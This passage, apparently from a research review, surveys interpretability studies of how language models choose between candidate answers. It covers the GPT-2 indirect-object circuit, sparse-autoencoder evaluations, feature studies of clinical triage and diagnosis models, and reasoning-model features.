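Both women belong to a single answer, "them", so attention to both is not evidence of two rival candidates. Attention patterns can also mislead. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024) reports that a head can attend from a pronoun to the right noun without affecting how accurately the model translates the pronoun. Dang and colleagues, however, tested their attention heads with interventions. Swapping in the key or the value computed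 for "bike" sharply lowered the probability of "them", but swapping the query at the last word made no difference. The choice therefore depended on how the model had represented the second noun, not on the last word's query.

A feature-level study could start from prompts like one in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026), "The technician told the customer that she". The continuation "could pay with cash" makes "she" the customer, while "had completed the repair" makes her the technician. Researchers could look for features of both roles at "she", suppress the features for one role, and check whether those for the other become more active and whether the continuation changes.

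### How GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John

Much more is known about how models complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, arrives at "Mary". Across sentences of this type, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of cases. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

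Both names are available from the start because both are in the prompt. The model then goes through three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" or to the word after it, and record where the repeated name first appeared.
2. At the final "to", four heads collect this information from the second "John". They change the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to "John".
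3. Three of these later heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The name movers copy almost any name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a single name, that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they replaced the signal from the four inhibiting heads with one from sentences containing three unrelated names, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

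As a simplified example of inhibition, suppose a name mover gives each name an attention score of 2, and inhibition lowers John's score to 0. Attention weights come from scores the same way probabilities come from logits, so Mary gets 88% of the attention and John gets 12%. If full attention to a name adds 4 to its logit, Mary's logit rises by 3.5 and John's by 0.5. Without inhibition, both would rise by 2.

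The model selects Mary by attending less to John, and nothing in these three steps identifies Mary as the person who should get the drink. As in the late suppression described earlier, the vector at "John" stays the same and only its effect on the output falls. Someone looking for a weakened "John" feature at that position would therefore not find one.

The inhibiting heads transmit both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more. They can therefore suppress a candidate without encoding its name. A feature that meant "ignore the fourth word" could determine which of two listed diseases the model chooses, and researchers who searched only for disease features would miss it.

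When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the difference between the logits fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. An intervention that has little effect is therefore weak evidence that a component played no part. For example, if suppressing the biliary features in the preeclampsia case had changed nothing, other features might have compensated.

Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in all, which reproduce 87% of the logit difference on their own. But a targeted search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the explanation is incomplete. The circuit also includes two heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to, even when that name is the right one. The researchers speculate that this hedging lowers the model's loss when it makes a mistake.

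### Why the sentence is not ambiguous

Mary is the only sensible recipient, because John is unlikely to give a drink to himself. The prompt also supplies both names, so the model doesn't have to generate a candidate. It only has to apply a rule that depends more on repetition than on meaning. Wang and colleagues showed this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. Mary was still the obvious answer, but the model gave John a higher probability than Mary 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%.

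The prompt would be ambiguous if a third person, say Anna, gave the drink. Either Mary or John could then receive it, and neither name would be repeated. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, but only as a source of neutral activations for their interventions. Studying how the model handles those sentences would bear more directly on whether it holds rival candidates at once.

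### Testing sparse features on a known circuit

The Mary and John task is also useful for testing SAEs. Researchers normally can't tell whether an SAE has found the right features, because they don't know what those are, but for this task they have a good idea. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used the circuit to set a standard for evaluating SAEs.

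They described each prompt by three facts: who receives the object, who is repeated, and which name comes first. For each possible value of a fact they computed a vector, for example

u(recipient is Mary) = average activation when Mary is the recipient − average activation over all prompts

The researchers changed the recipient from Mary to Anna at some point in the circuit by subtracting Mary's vector and adding Anna's. At least 80% of the time, the model then made the same prediction as when they inserted activations from a real prompt about Anna. So someone who knows the right vectors can usually control the model's prediction with one swap.

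They then asked how closely SAE features could match this. For each prompt, a search procedure chose a few features to remove and a few to add, to get as close as possible to the activation for the new prompt. The search ignored labels, so it could choose features that nobody understood.

Editing up to six features in SAEs trained on activations from this task could change the order of the names, but could change the recipient only slightly. For the repeated name, the test was mostly uninformative because leaving the activation unedited often gave the same prediction. The SAE features failed in the queries of the name movers, where the test was informative. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed edits to 32 or more features to have a clear effect, and some edits removed nearly everything the SAE had found in the activation. These SAEs controlled the model no better than task-trained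 SAEs with random feature directions.

The features did better on interpretability. Makelov and colleagues scored each proposed description of a feature by its F1, which combines how often the description holds when the feature is active with how often the feature is active when the description holds. If a feature is active on 40 of the 50 prompts where Mary is the recipient, and on 10 others, both rates are 0.8 and so is the F1. Many features had high-scoring descriptions, which fitted what was already known about each head. Features that are easy to interpret are evidently not always good for controlling the model, so researchers need to test interpretability and control separately.

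The most important result for rival candidates is what Makelov and colleagues call feature occlusion. The query of one name mover contains information about both names, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But the SAEs consistently found features for individual recipients and hardly any for repeated names. The recipients' vectors were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, the SAEs found more features for the repeated names.

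An SAE can therefore reveal only one of two candidates even though the model represents both in the same place and both affect the answer. The researchers reproduced the effect in toy models but did not tune their SAEs exhaustively. It is unclear whether the much larger transcoder used on Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same weakness.

Features can also mislead when they do appear. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared SAE features on prompts that GPT-2 small got right with those on prompts it got wrong. The feature most closely associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object in the prompt was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, compared with 19 of the other 255.

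There is little evidence that the model fails because it confuses house keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names. Setting the feature to zero did not improve accuracy on the 45 prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature was also the strongest correlate of failure in only one of five runs with different random prompts. The failures need not involve the wrong name, because the researchers counted any next word except the right name as an error.

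### Retrieving one item from a list

GPT-2 small chooses between two people, but a model often has to find one item among many. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the question "Who loves pie?" has one answer, and a model could reach it in several ways. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found three of them working at once in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters:

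- The positional mechanism works out that "pie" is in the second clause and takes the name from there.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the item that the model has linked to "pie".
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the word "Ann" itself. Models need something like this because they read "Ann" before "pie", so the vector at "Ann" cannot contain any information about pie.

These mechanisms normally give the same answer, so the researchers used two texts to separate them. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the vector at the last position of the second text into the first. The model should then answer "jam" if the vector held a position (the second clause), "ale" if it held the name Ann,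 and "pie" if it held a pointer to "pie".

With 20 pairs in the text, position largely determined the answer for the first and last pairs. For pairs in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring pairs. When the positional and lexical mechanisms pointed to nearby items, the lexical signal grew stronger and the positional signal weaker. A reflexive signal suppressed a nearby lexical signal.

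Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized the process in a formula for the score of item i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the items that the three mechanisms point to, and each w is a weight. A bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that is largest for the middle items. The formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using position alone gave a similarity of 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability.

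The formula adds the three contributions and has no term for one mechanism suppressing another. Since it fits so well, the suppression can account for only a small part of the model's behaviour in this task. The model mostly seems to add up the support for each candidate independently and then compare the totals, as the medical cases also suggested.

However, these three mechanisms don't amount to separate hypotheses. In an ordinary text they all point to the same person, and they select different people here only because the researchers created a conflict. The bell curve is slightly closer to a differential diagnosis because it gives some support to several neighbouring items at once. But that support reflects uncertainty about an item's position in the text, and a model could have it without comparing the evidence for different items.

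### What graphs with fixed attention leave out

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so a graph of the Mary and John sentence would miss the most important step. In the simplified calculation above, it would show that "Mary" contributes 3.5 to the Mary logit and "John" contributes 0.5 to the John logit, but not why the first contribution is larger. The signal that John is repeated works by changing the queries, so it has no edge to the answer along this route. Interventions that hold attention fixed would miss its effect too, because the name movers would keep attending to Mary even if the signal were removed.

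In diagnosis, too, Claude 3.5 Haiku could have rejected biliary disease by attending less to the findings that support it, and neither the preeclampsia graph nor the intervention would have shown this. Hanna and Ameisen also froze attention in their 2026 graphs of planning.

Researchers can recover the missing step by splitting attention scores into contributions from features. A score is the product of a query and a key, and an SAE describes the vectors behind both as sums of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair:

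(activation of query-side feature) × (activation of key-side feature) × (weight of the pair in that head)

Other terms cover constant offsets and the SAE's reconstruction error. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this approach on GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. Their feature-level account of the Mary and John task largely agreed with the circuit of attention heads, with slight differences depending on which name came first.

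In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) extended the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph. They could then explain why the model attends to the first "Sally" in the Aunt Sally example. The relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally" in these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated, much as the spare name movers do in GPT-2.

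### Choosing from a list of answers

One of their cases is a multiple-choice question. The prompt asks in which year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". As with Aunt Sally, the original graph traced this answer only to the letter B in the prompt.

Kamath and colleagues found that "correct answer" features are active on the tokens for 1945. A small group of attention heads tends to attend to tokens with these features, and more strongly when the prompt looks like a multiple-choice question. To test this, they suppressed the features on option B, and in some runs also added them to option A or C. The model's answer changed.

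The chosen option is therefore marked before the model attends to it. For option A, at least, that mark cannot come from a comparison with the other options, because when the model processes "1776" it has read the question but neither of the other years. The model could compare the options later, when it divides its attention among them, but it could also have recognized 1945 as the right year without considering the alternatives. In the graph, the "correct answer" features appear to draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide how the model combines the two.

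Another case shows more clearly that a model can evaluate an answer without generating one of its own, to use Lipton's terms. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they clash. Swapping the features for yellow and red in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares, as they had expected. A model might confirm or reject a proposed diagnosis in a similar way, without having any alternative diagnosis active.

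Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains the score at each position better than the competition between positions. An option can receive the most attention because its own score is high or because something has lowered the other scores, and researchers still have to look for the second cause by hand. They could do this with a medical prompt that lists two diseases and then adds a test result confirming one of them. If the result lowered the other disease's attention score through a specific pair of features, that would be direct evidence that one hypothesis suppresses another. If the score stayed the same and the other disease lost attention only because the attention weights must add up to 1, the model would be choosing between the two without either inhibiting the other.

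## Sparse features in clinical language models and their weight in the answer

The preeclampsia experiment tested a single prompt. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examined models' internal signals on dozens or hundreds of clinical cases. That is enough cases to measure how often disease features are active, how often two rivals are active together, and how much they affect the answer, but the studies mostly measured signals that separate medical text from other text, or urgent cases from routine ones. None reports tracking features for two rival diagnoses in the same patient. Several did change an internal signal and check whether the answers changed, which gives some evidence of how much such signals affect the answer.

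### One patient, two answer formats

Triage is the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. An earlier benchmark reported that a model underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies when it had to pick from fixed options, but models can perform quite differently on the same cases when they reply freely. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) investigated where in the model this difference arises.

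The study tested three open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, on 60 cases. Each case is a message from a patient. In one version, the prompt ends with the message, and the model replies in its own words. In the other, the message is followed by 50 to 60 tokens of instructions asking for one letter: A to monitor the problem at home, B to see a doctor in the next few weeks, C to see one within 24 to 48 hours, or D to go to the emergency room. Two other language models converted the free replies into letters. For half the cases, either of two neighbouring letters counted as correct.

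The smaller Gemma scored 71.7% in free text and 55.0% when answering by letter, while the larger one scored 71.7% in free text and 81.7% by letter. Qwen also did slightly better with letters, but the difference could easily be due to chance. None of these scores is very impressive, because C was acceptable in 38 of the 60 cases, so a model that always answered C would have scored 63%.

The smaller Gemma's trouble answering by letter came largely from the layout of the options. It got 14 cases right only in free text, and in 13 of them it had picked the letter B while its written answer was option C. When the researchers reassigned the letters in every other possible order, its average accuracy rose to 69.8%.

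Free text also let the larger Gemma give conditional answers, which a single letter cannot express, and it did so in four cases. For one patient with signs of high blood pressure, the answer was to go to the emergency room if the reading was over 180/120, to go to a clinic the same or next day if it was between 140 and 180, and otherwise to see a doctor within two weeks. A clinician judged three of the four answers appropriate. These answers give alternatives and the evidence that would decide between them, but the alternatives concern urgency rather than the cause of the symptoms.

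### Features active when the model picks a letter

The researchers chose three SAE features per layer that they call medical. For the larger Gemma and Qwen, they compared the 60 patient messages with 30 everyday ones on topics such as puppies and sourdough, and kept only features active on at least 70% of the medical messages and at most 10% of the everyday ones. This rule almost inevitably excludes disease features, because a "heart attack" feature active on the three or four relevant patients would fail the 70% cutoff. The smaller Gemma's features came from earlier work with exam questions. They were most active on words such as "blood" in "white blood cell count", and each was active on only 26 to 44 of the 60 cases.

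All these features are active on the patient's message, almost identically in both formats. Much of that similarity is guaranteed, because the models read from left to right and the message is the same. But at the last token before the model writes its letter, none of the medical features was active in any of the 60 cases, in all three models.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues used three methods to find out what was active at that token instead. First, they applied a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description, to the larger Gemma. In all 60 cases, the description was mainly about the multiple-choice format and mentioned medical content second. Next, they listed the 20 most active features in each format. Of the features listed only for the letter format, 87% to 95% peaked outside the patient's message, on the added instructions or answer key. Finally,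 in the two Gemma models, they estimated each feature's contribution to each letter's logit, using the same kind of product that gives the link between two transcoder features. Features that peaked on the added text accounted for 93.2% of the total in the smaller Gemma and 91.9% in the larger one. The medical features contributed nothing because they were inactive.

The researchers describe the features as correlates of the format effect and do not conclude that the format decides the answer and the patient hardly matters. They point out that the calculation leaves out all later layers, which make up about a third of the larger Gemma. Attention in those layers could still bring in information about the patient. The percentages are also based on the total size of the contributions, regardless of direction. The model's choice depends on the winning letter's lead over the runner-up, and in the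 larger Gemma, features that peaked on the patient's message supplied 22.6% of that lead.

A feature can also peak on the added text and still represent something clinical. That text includes "Go to the ER now", which the model reads after the patient's message. This method would have counted the "correct answer" features that Kamath and colleagues found in a multiple-choice question as format features.

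A separate test suggests that the medical features were the wrong thing to look for. The researchers trained probes on the SAE features to separate emergencies from other cases and scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency (0.5 is chance). On the patient's message, the AUC was 0.95 to 1.00. At the last token, where all the medical features were inactive, it was still about 0.87 in the smaller Gemma and 0.80 to 0.84 in the larger one. In Qwen it fell to chance. But Qwen correctly chose A for five of the eight mildest cases, so some information about the patient must have reached its answer by a route that the probe did not detect.

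The interventions in this study were few and weak. In the smaller Gemma, the researchers removed the three features most aligned with the difference between formats, and separately pushed the activations away from the letter format. These changes altered at most 2 of the 60 answers. Removing the features removed only 0.4% of the activation vector's length on average, so a null result was likely whatever the features do.

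This test did not involve removing the medical features. In the earlier work on the smaller Gemma, removing them substantially lowered accuracy on medical exam questions and left other subjects unaffected. So the features matter to some answers, even though they are inactive just before the answer letter. They could act earlier, while the model reads the case, and affect the answer through attention.

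### Clear signals of danger and uncorrected errors

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested interventions much more thoroughly to find out whether researchers who can read a danger signal inside a model can use it to correct the model's mistakes. Their 400 cases included 144 hazards, in which the patient needed action, and 256 benign cases. Qwen 2.5 7B, replying in free text, flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). Yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982 at the best layer and at least 0.954 at every layer.

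The researchers describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but the two figures they subtract measure different things. An AUC measures how well a score ranks cases, whereas 45% is the share of hazards the model flagged at whatever threshold its replies implied. The 45% is also probably too low, because the script that searched the replies for fixed keywords missed some warnings phrased in the third person. A better script raised the figure to 73%.

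The probe's score may also be inflated. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were physician-written, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real. A probe that recognized only whether a case was physician-written would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The reported 0.982 is well above that, so the model very likely represents something about danger, but writing style could account for part of the score.

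To act on the signal, Basu and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 14 activations. They found 3,695 features that differed significantly between hazards and benign cases. While the model wrote its reply, they set the 20 most strongly associated features to their average level in correctly flagged hazards, or to twice that level. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted none of the 65 correct warnings. Changing random features also had no effect.

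The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change, as spare attention heads do in GPT-2 small. Limitations of their SAE could explain the result more simply. They trained it on only 62,662 activation vectors, fewer than four per feature, while Bricken and colleagues had used billions. It also wasn't very sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active per token, compared with about 58 in the SAE that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used for the smaller Gemma. When so many features are active, 20 of them probably make up a small part of the activation.

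The target level could also be a problem. The researchers selected features that distinguish hazards from benign cases, and the high AUC implies that missed hazards carry much the same signal as detected ones. If so, the features in missed hazards were already near the level the researchers set them to.

The other methods had small effects. The most successful one subtracted the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones and added the difference at layer 23. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but caused the model to miss 4 of the 65 it had detected. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five and caused five new misses, which was no better than a random direction. The researchers tested the method on the same cases they used to compute the difference. The comparison also excludes the benign cases, where steering toward urgency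 might cause false alarms.

The researchers also tried Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computations through 33,732 labelled medical concepts. Switching off the concepts associated with a hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct warnings. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 of the missed hazards and spoiled 29 of the correct warnings, so the labels gave no useful control over the model's answers.

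The main limitation for the question of rival diagnoses is that "hazard" is a broad label rather than a diagnosis. Its 18 categories range from anaphylaxis and obstetric emergencies to drug interactions and breaches of privacy. A signal common to all of them could show that something is wrong without showing what, and the only alternative considered is that nothing is wrong.

### Features that do change medical answers

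Sparse features can affect a clinical model's answer. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked six medical models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then rephrased the questions without changing their meaning. The rephrasing flipped the answer in 8% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. They studied 158 flips in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma, using ready-made sparse autoencoders, and found a feature at layer 17 that tracks how the question is framed. Removing it undid 45% of the change that rephrasing caused in the margin between "yes" and "no", and reversed 15% of the flips.

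This feature clearly influences the answer, but it represents the wording of the question rather than anything about the patient's lungs. The two percentages also show that a feature can account for nearly half of the shift in a margin and still rarely change which answer the model gives. The two triage studies counted only changed answers, so they could have missed such effects.

Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, report that strengthening reasoning-specific features improved accuracy on every medical benchmark they tried. It also made the written reasoning longer, and the extra text may explain the improvement. Here too, the features concern how the model works through a question rather than which disease it is considering.

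### Features from hospital notes

Features learned from general web text may describe clinical language poorly. Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) trained SAEs on a billion tokens from 50,000 notes in MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records, to study two open medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-70B. They also tested these models and GPT-5 on 355 systematic variations of cancer cases that physicians had checked. The task was to determine the cancer's stage, meaning how far it has spread. Changing only the format of the prompt shifted accuracy by more than 50%, and the models sometimes gave a definite stage when the case didn't contain enough information for one.

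A doctor would keep several stages open in such a case, so a natural test would be to check whether features for more than one stage were active. Modi and colleagues instead summarize results on how each model distributes information among its features. In MedGemma, high-activation features represent which word is present, and low-activation features represent what it means in context. OpenBioLLM spreads information more evenly. The two models also responded differently to retrieved information, and the researchers warn that a fix for one architecture could harm another.

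If MedGemma's pattern is common, it affects any search for rival diagnoses. Researchers often start with the most active features, as in the triage study's lists of 20. In MedGemma, such a list could contain mostly features for words in the patient's notes. A feature for a disease that the model inferred from context, but nobody named, might be too weak to make the list.

### Maps of medical knowledge

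In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) tried to find the layers that handle ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs in five models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. They used four methods, none of which involves sparse features: checking whether activations for related prompts cluster together, measuring how sensitive the output is to each layer's weights, removing whole layers, and swapping a layer's output between two prompts.

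In Llama3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, most medical knowledge appeared in the first half. Symptoms mapped to layers 0–9 and 15–40, and diseases to layers 0–5 or possibly 27–37. In Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, most of the evidence pointed to the second half instead, so there is apparently no standard place to look for a diagnosis.

The maps are coarse, and the clustering for diseases was weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a prompt is as close to another group as to its own, Llama's best layer scored 0.16 and MedGemma's scored −0.03. Llama's best layer was layer 58, far outside the range on the map, because the clustering method marks the layers where the score rises fastest rather than where it is highest. Removing single layers from Llama or GPT-OSS usually did little damage to the answer, so these models evidently have considerable redundancy.

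The swapping method does involve two rival diagnoses. In one pair of prompts, a patient has memory problems and the model has to give the most likely cause. The expected answer is dementia if the patient is 75 and epilepsy if the patient is 5. Marinescu and colleagues ran the prompt about the child but inserted one layer's output from the prompt about the older patient. If D is the logit for "dementia" minus the logit for "epilepsy", the effect of the swap is

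[D(swapped) − D(child)] / [D(older patient) − D(child)]

Suppose D is 4 for the older patient, −2 for the child and 1 after the swap. The effect is then 3/6, so that layer carries enough information about age to move the model halfway from one diagnosis to the other.

This shows where the patient's age affects the choice, but not whether the model represented both diseases. D is a difference, so it rises by 3 whether the dementia logit goes up by 3 or the epilepsy logit goes down by 3. Measuring the two logits separately would not rule out that the model produced "dementia" directly from "75" and "memory".

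### Measuring rival diagnoses from outputs alone

*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of rival diagnoses, though it doesn't look inside the model. The researchers split each patient's case into separate findings and showed the model different subsets of them, always with the same lettered list of candidate diagnoses. They tested five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 900 cases from three datasets. They used eight findings for each of the 500 DDXPlus cases, which gives 256 possible subsets per case.

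For each subset T, they recorded the log probability s of each diagnosis's letter and calculated a margin for the diagnosis d under study:

v(T) = s(d) − (highest s among the other diagnoses)

A positive margin means the model assigns d a higher probability than its closest competitor. The difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the margin doesn't change merely because probabilities have to sum to 1.

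The next step is to find out how findings work together. For two findings a and b, the interaction is

I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

The interaction between two findings is zero if their effects add up. Suppose wheezing alone raises the margin for asthma by 3 and a history of asthma alone raises it by 2, but together they raise it by only 4. The interaction is −1, because the two findings carry some of the same information. Liao and colleagues extend this to larger groups by adding and subtracting the margins of all the subsets. On DDXPlus, groups of three findings mattered most.

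A negative interaction is often appropriate in a differential diagnosis, though it may look as if the model is ignoring evidence or turning it against the right answer. A finding that supports pneumonia should lower the margin for asthma, and a rash can be important evidence for lupus but irrelevant to a hernia. The researchers therefore gave each finding a role relative to the diagnosis under study, such as supporting it, supporting a competitor or counting against it. Interactions they labelled as conflict or cancellation between diagnoses made up 47.1% of the total strength on DDXPlus, 45.8% on CupCase and 52.2% on MedCase.

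Five medical reviewers then judged 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus without knowing which model or category they came from. They considered 36 of the 40 interactions in the conflict category valid and the other 4 questionable. All 11 invalid interactions involved absent findings. For instance, the statement that a patient had not travelled recently increased support for asthma or for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

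The share of nearly half depends partly on the labelling rule, which classes many interactions as conflicts because they mix evidence for the diagnosis with evidence for a competing one. But the reviewers' judgements don't depend on that rule, and they are good evidence that these models often weigh findings against each other in a clinically sensible way.

It doesn't follow that rival diagnoses affect each other inside the model. Return to the man with chest pain, and suppose that embolism, heart attack and pneumonia start with equal scores. A cough with fever raises the score for pneumonia by 2, and an abnormal heart tracing raises the score for heart attack by 2. Either finding alone puts embolism 2 behind its closest competitor. With both, embolism is still only 2 behind, since the margin counts only the closest one. The interaction is

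−2 − (−2) − (−2) + 0 = 2

This interaction is substantial, even though each finding added a fixed amount to one disease and no disease influenced another. It arises only because the margin switches from one competitor to another. Liao and colleagues state that their scores describe the model's behaviour and do not explain what happens inside it. The prompt also lists the candidates, so the audit tests how the model selects among them, not how it generates them.

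The studies therefore divide as follows on rival diagnoses:

| Study | Measured inside the model | Rival diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Features for medical text and answer format; urgency | Not measured |
| Basu and colleagues | Hazard or no hazard | Not measured |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | A feature for the framing of a question | Not measured |
| Modi and colleagues | How features encode words and context | None reported |
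| Marinescu and colleagues | The effect of each layer on two answers | Compared only as logits |
| Liao and colleagues | Nothing | Compared from outputs |

Researchers could combine the two approaches, because the audit and the X-ray study both used a 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, and SAEs for it already exist. They could take a case from the audit in which one finding supports embolism and another supports heart attack, and record the features for both diseases as they add each finding. As with features P and B, they would mainly need to check whether the embolism feature, or its effect on the embolism logit, weakens when they add the finding that supports heart attack.

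To test whether a language model holds several diagnoses at once, researchers would first have to find its disease features, which may not match the names doctors use. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* describes sparse features in a model trained on sequences of hospital events rather than on language. These features divide up clinical conditions differently from the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnoses. If language models do the same, a search for one "embolism" feature and one "heart attack" feature could fail even in a model that represents both possibilities.

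## Written alternatives and internal features in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Given the case of the man with chest pain, such a model might write that a heart attack is most likely and then add, "Alternatively, this could be a pulmonary embolism." The text contains two hypotheses and the start of a comparison. The model's activations while it writes this might contain the same comparison, or they might contain little more than the information needed to start a sentence with "Alternatively".

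A feature for embolism could represent a candidate hypothesis, because it would be less active if the model turned to pneumonia instead. Researchers who study reasoning models have looked almost entirely for more general features, such as one for the act of turning to an alternative, which would be equally active for either disease and so could not represent a particular hypothesis.

### Features near ten words

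Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, searched for reasoning features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They compared R1's written reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that R1 used far more often, of the same type as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 and scored each feature as

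score = s_near × H^0.7 − s_far

Here s_near is the feature's share of all feature activity close to the ten words (from two tokens before to three tokens after), and s_far is its share everywhere else. H runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, so a feature that responds only to "wait" gets a low score. The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

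This procedure was very unlikely to find a feature for a particular hypothesis. A feature for embolism might be active near the word "alternatively" in a few medical texts, but not across thousands of mathematics and programming problems. The researchers also required each feature to be active in varied reasoning tasks. So at best, the 46 features represent considering alternatives in general.

Galichin and colleagues tested the features' influence by amplifying one at a time while the model wrote. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They then tried the nine that helped, and one that shortened the reasoning, on harder benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, where one uncertainty feature raised the score from 53.3%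 to 66.7%, or four more problems. Another feature made the reasoning 14% to 21% longer, depending on the benchmark.

The gains on MATH-500 are partly due to selection, because the researchers picked those nine features for doing well on it. The uncertainty feature with the large gain on AIME also slightly shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks, so its benefit can't have come from longer reasoning.

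Galichin and colleagues also found that an SAE trained on the original Llama model contained none of the 46 features. Further training on reasoning text alone produced 4% of them, and training on both the reasoning model and reasoning text produced 51% to 60%. They conclude that the features belong to reasoning rather than to general ability. But features that merely help a model write "wait" or "alternatively" would probably show the same pattern, because ordinary models use these words this way much less often.

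### Inserting and removing the cue words

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect SAEs to find words rather than reasoning. In its simplified model, an activation combines a cue, such as the signal for "wait", which always points in one direction, with a reasoning component that varies across many directions. If the cue has strength 1 and the reasoning component has the same overall strength spread over 100 directions, the reasoning component has a typical size of 0.1 in each direction. A sparsity penalty that shrinks every coefficient by 0.2, and sets those smaller than 0.2 to zero, leaves the cue at 0.8 but removes about 99% of the reasoning component, measured by squared size.

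The calculation assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is part of what Ma and colleagues need to test. They present the calculation only as motivation for their experiments.

The researchers tested 22 configurations (combinations of model, layer and dataset). In each, they took the 100 features that best separated written reasoning from ordinary web text, and inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the features became more active. Those figures include weak responses and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the main experiments, on three models, 23% to 66% of the candidate features had a large response.

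The researchers gave another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, 248 features that had not responded to inserted words. For each feature, it guessed what pattern the feature detected, wrote ordinary text with that pattern, and reworded the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most. It had up to ten rounds to find ordinary text that brought the feature above half its maximum on those passages, and rewordings that kept it below 5%. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down".

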